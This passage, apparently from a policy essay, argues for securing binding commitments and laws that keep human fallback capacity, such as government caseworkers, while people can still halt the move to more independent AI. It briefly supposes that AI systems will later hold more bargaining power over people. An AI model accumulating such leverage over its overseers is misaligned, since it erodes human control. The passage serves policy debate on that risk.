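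A government would also have to keep enforcing the rule. If it no longer depended on citizens for taxes or soldiers, it could cut the 28 caseworkers in the next budget, and citizens would have less power to object. Mohseni recommends securing binding commitments while people can still halt the move to more independent AI, because the AI will have more bargaining power later. Similarly, a law to preserve fallback capacity will be easiest to pass while ministries still employ people who know how to do the work, although it will also seem least necessary then.
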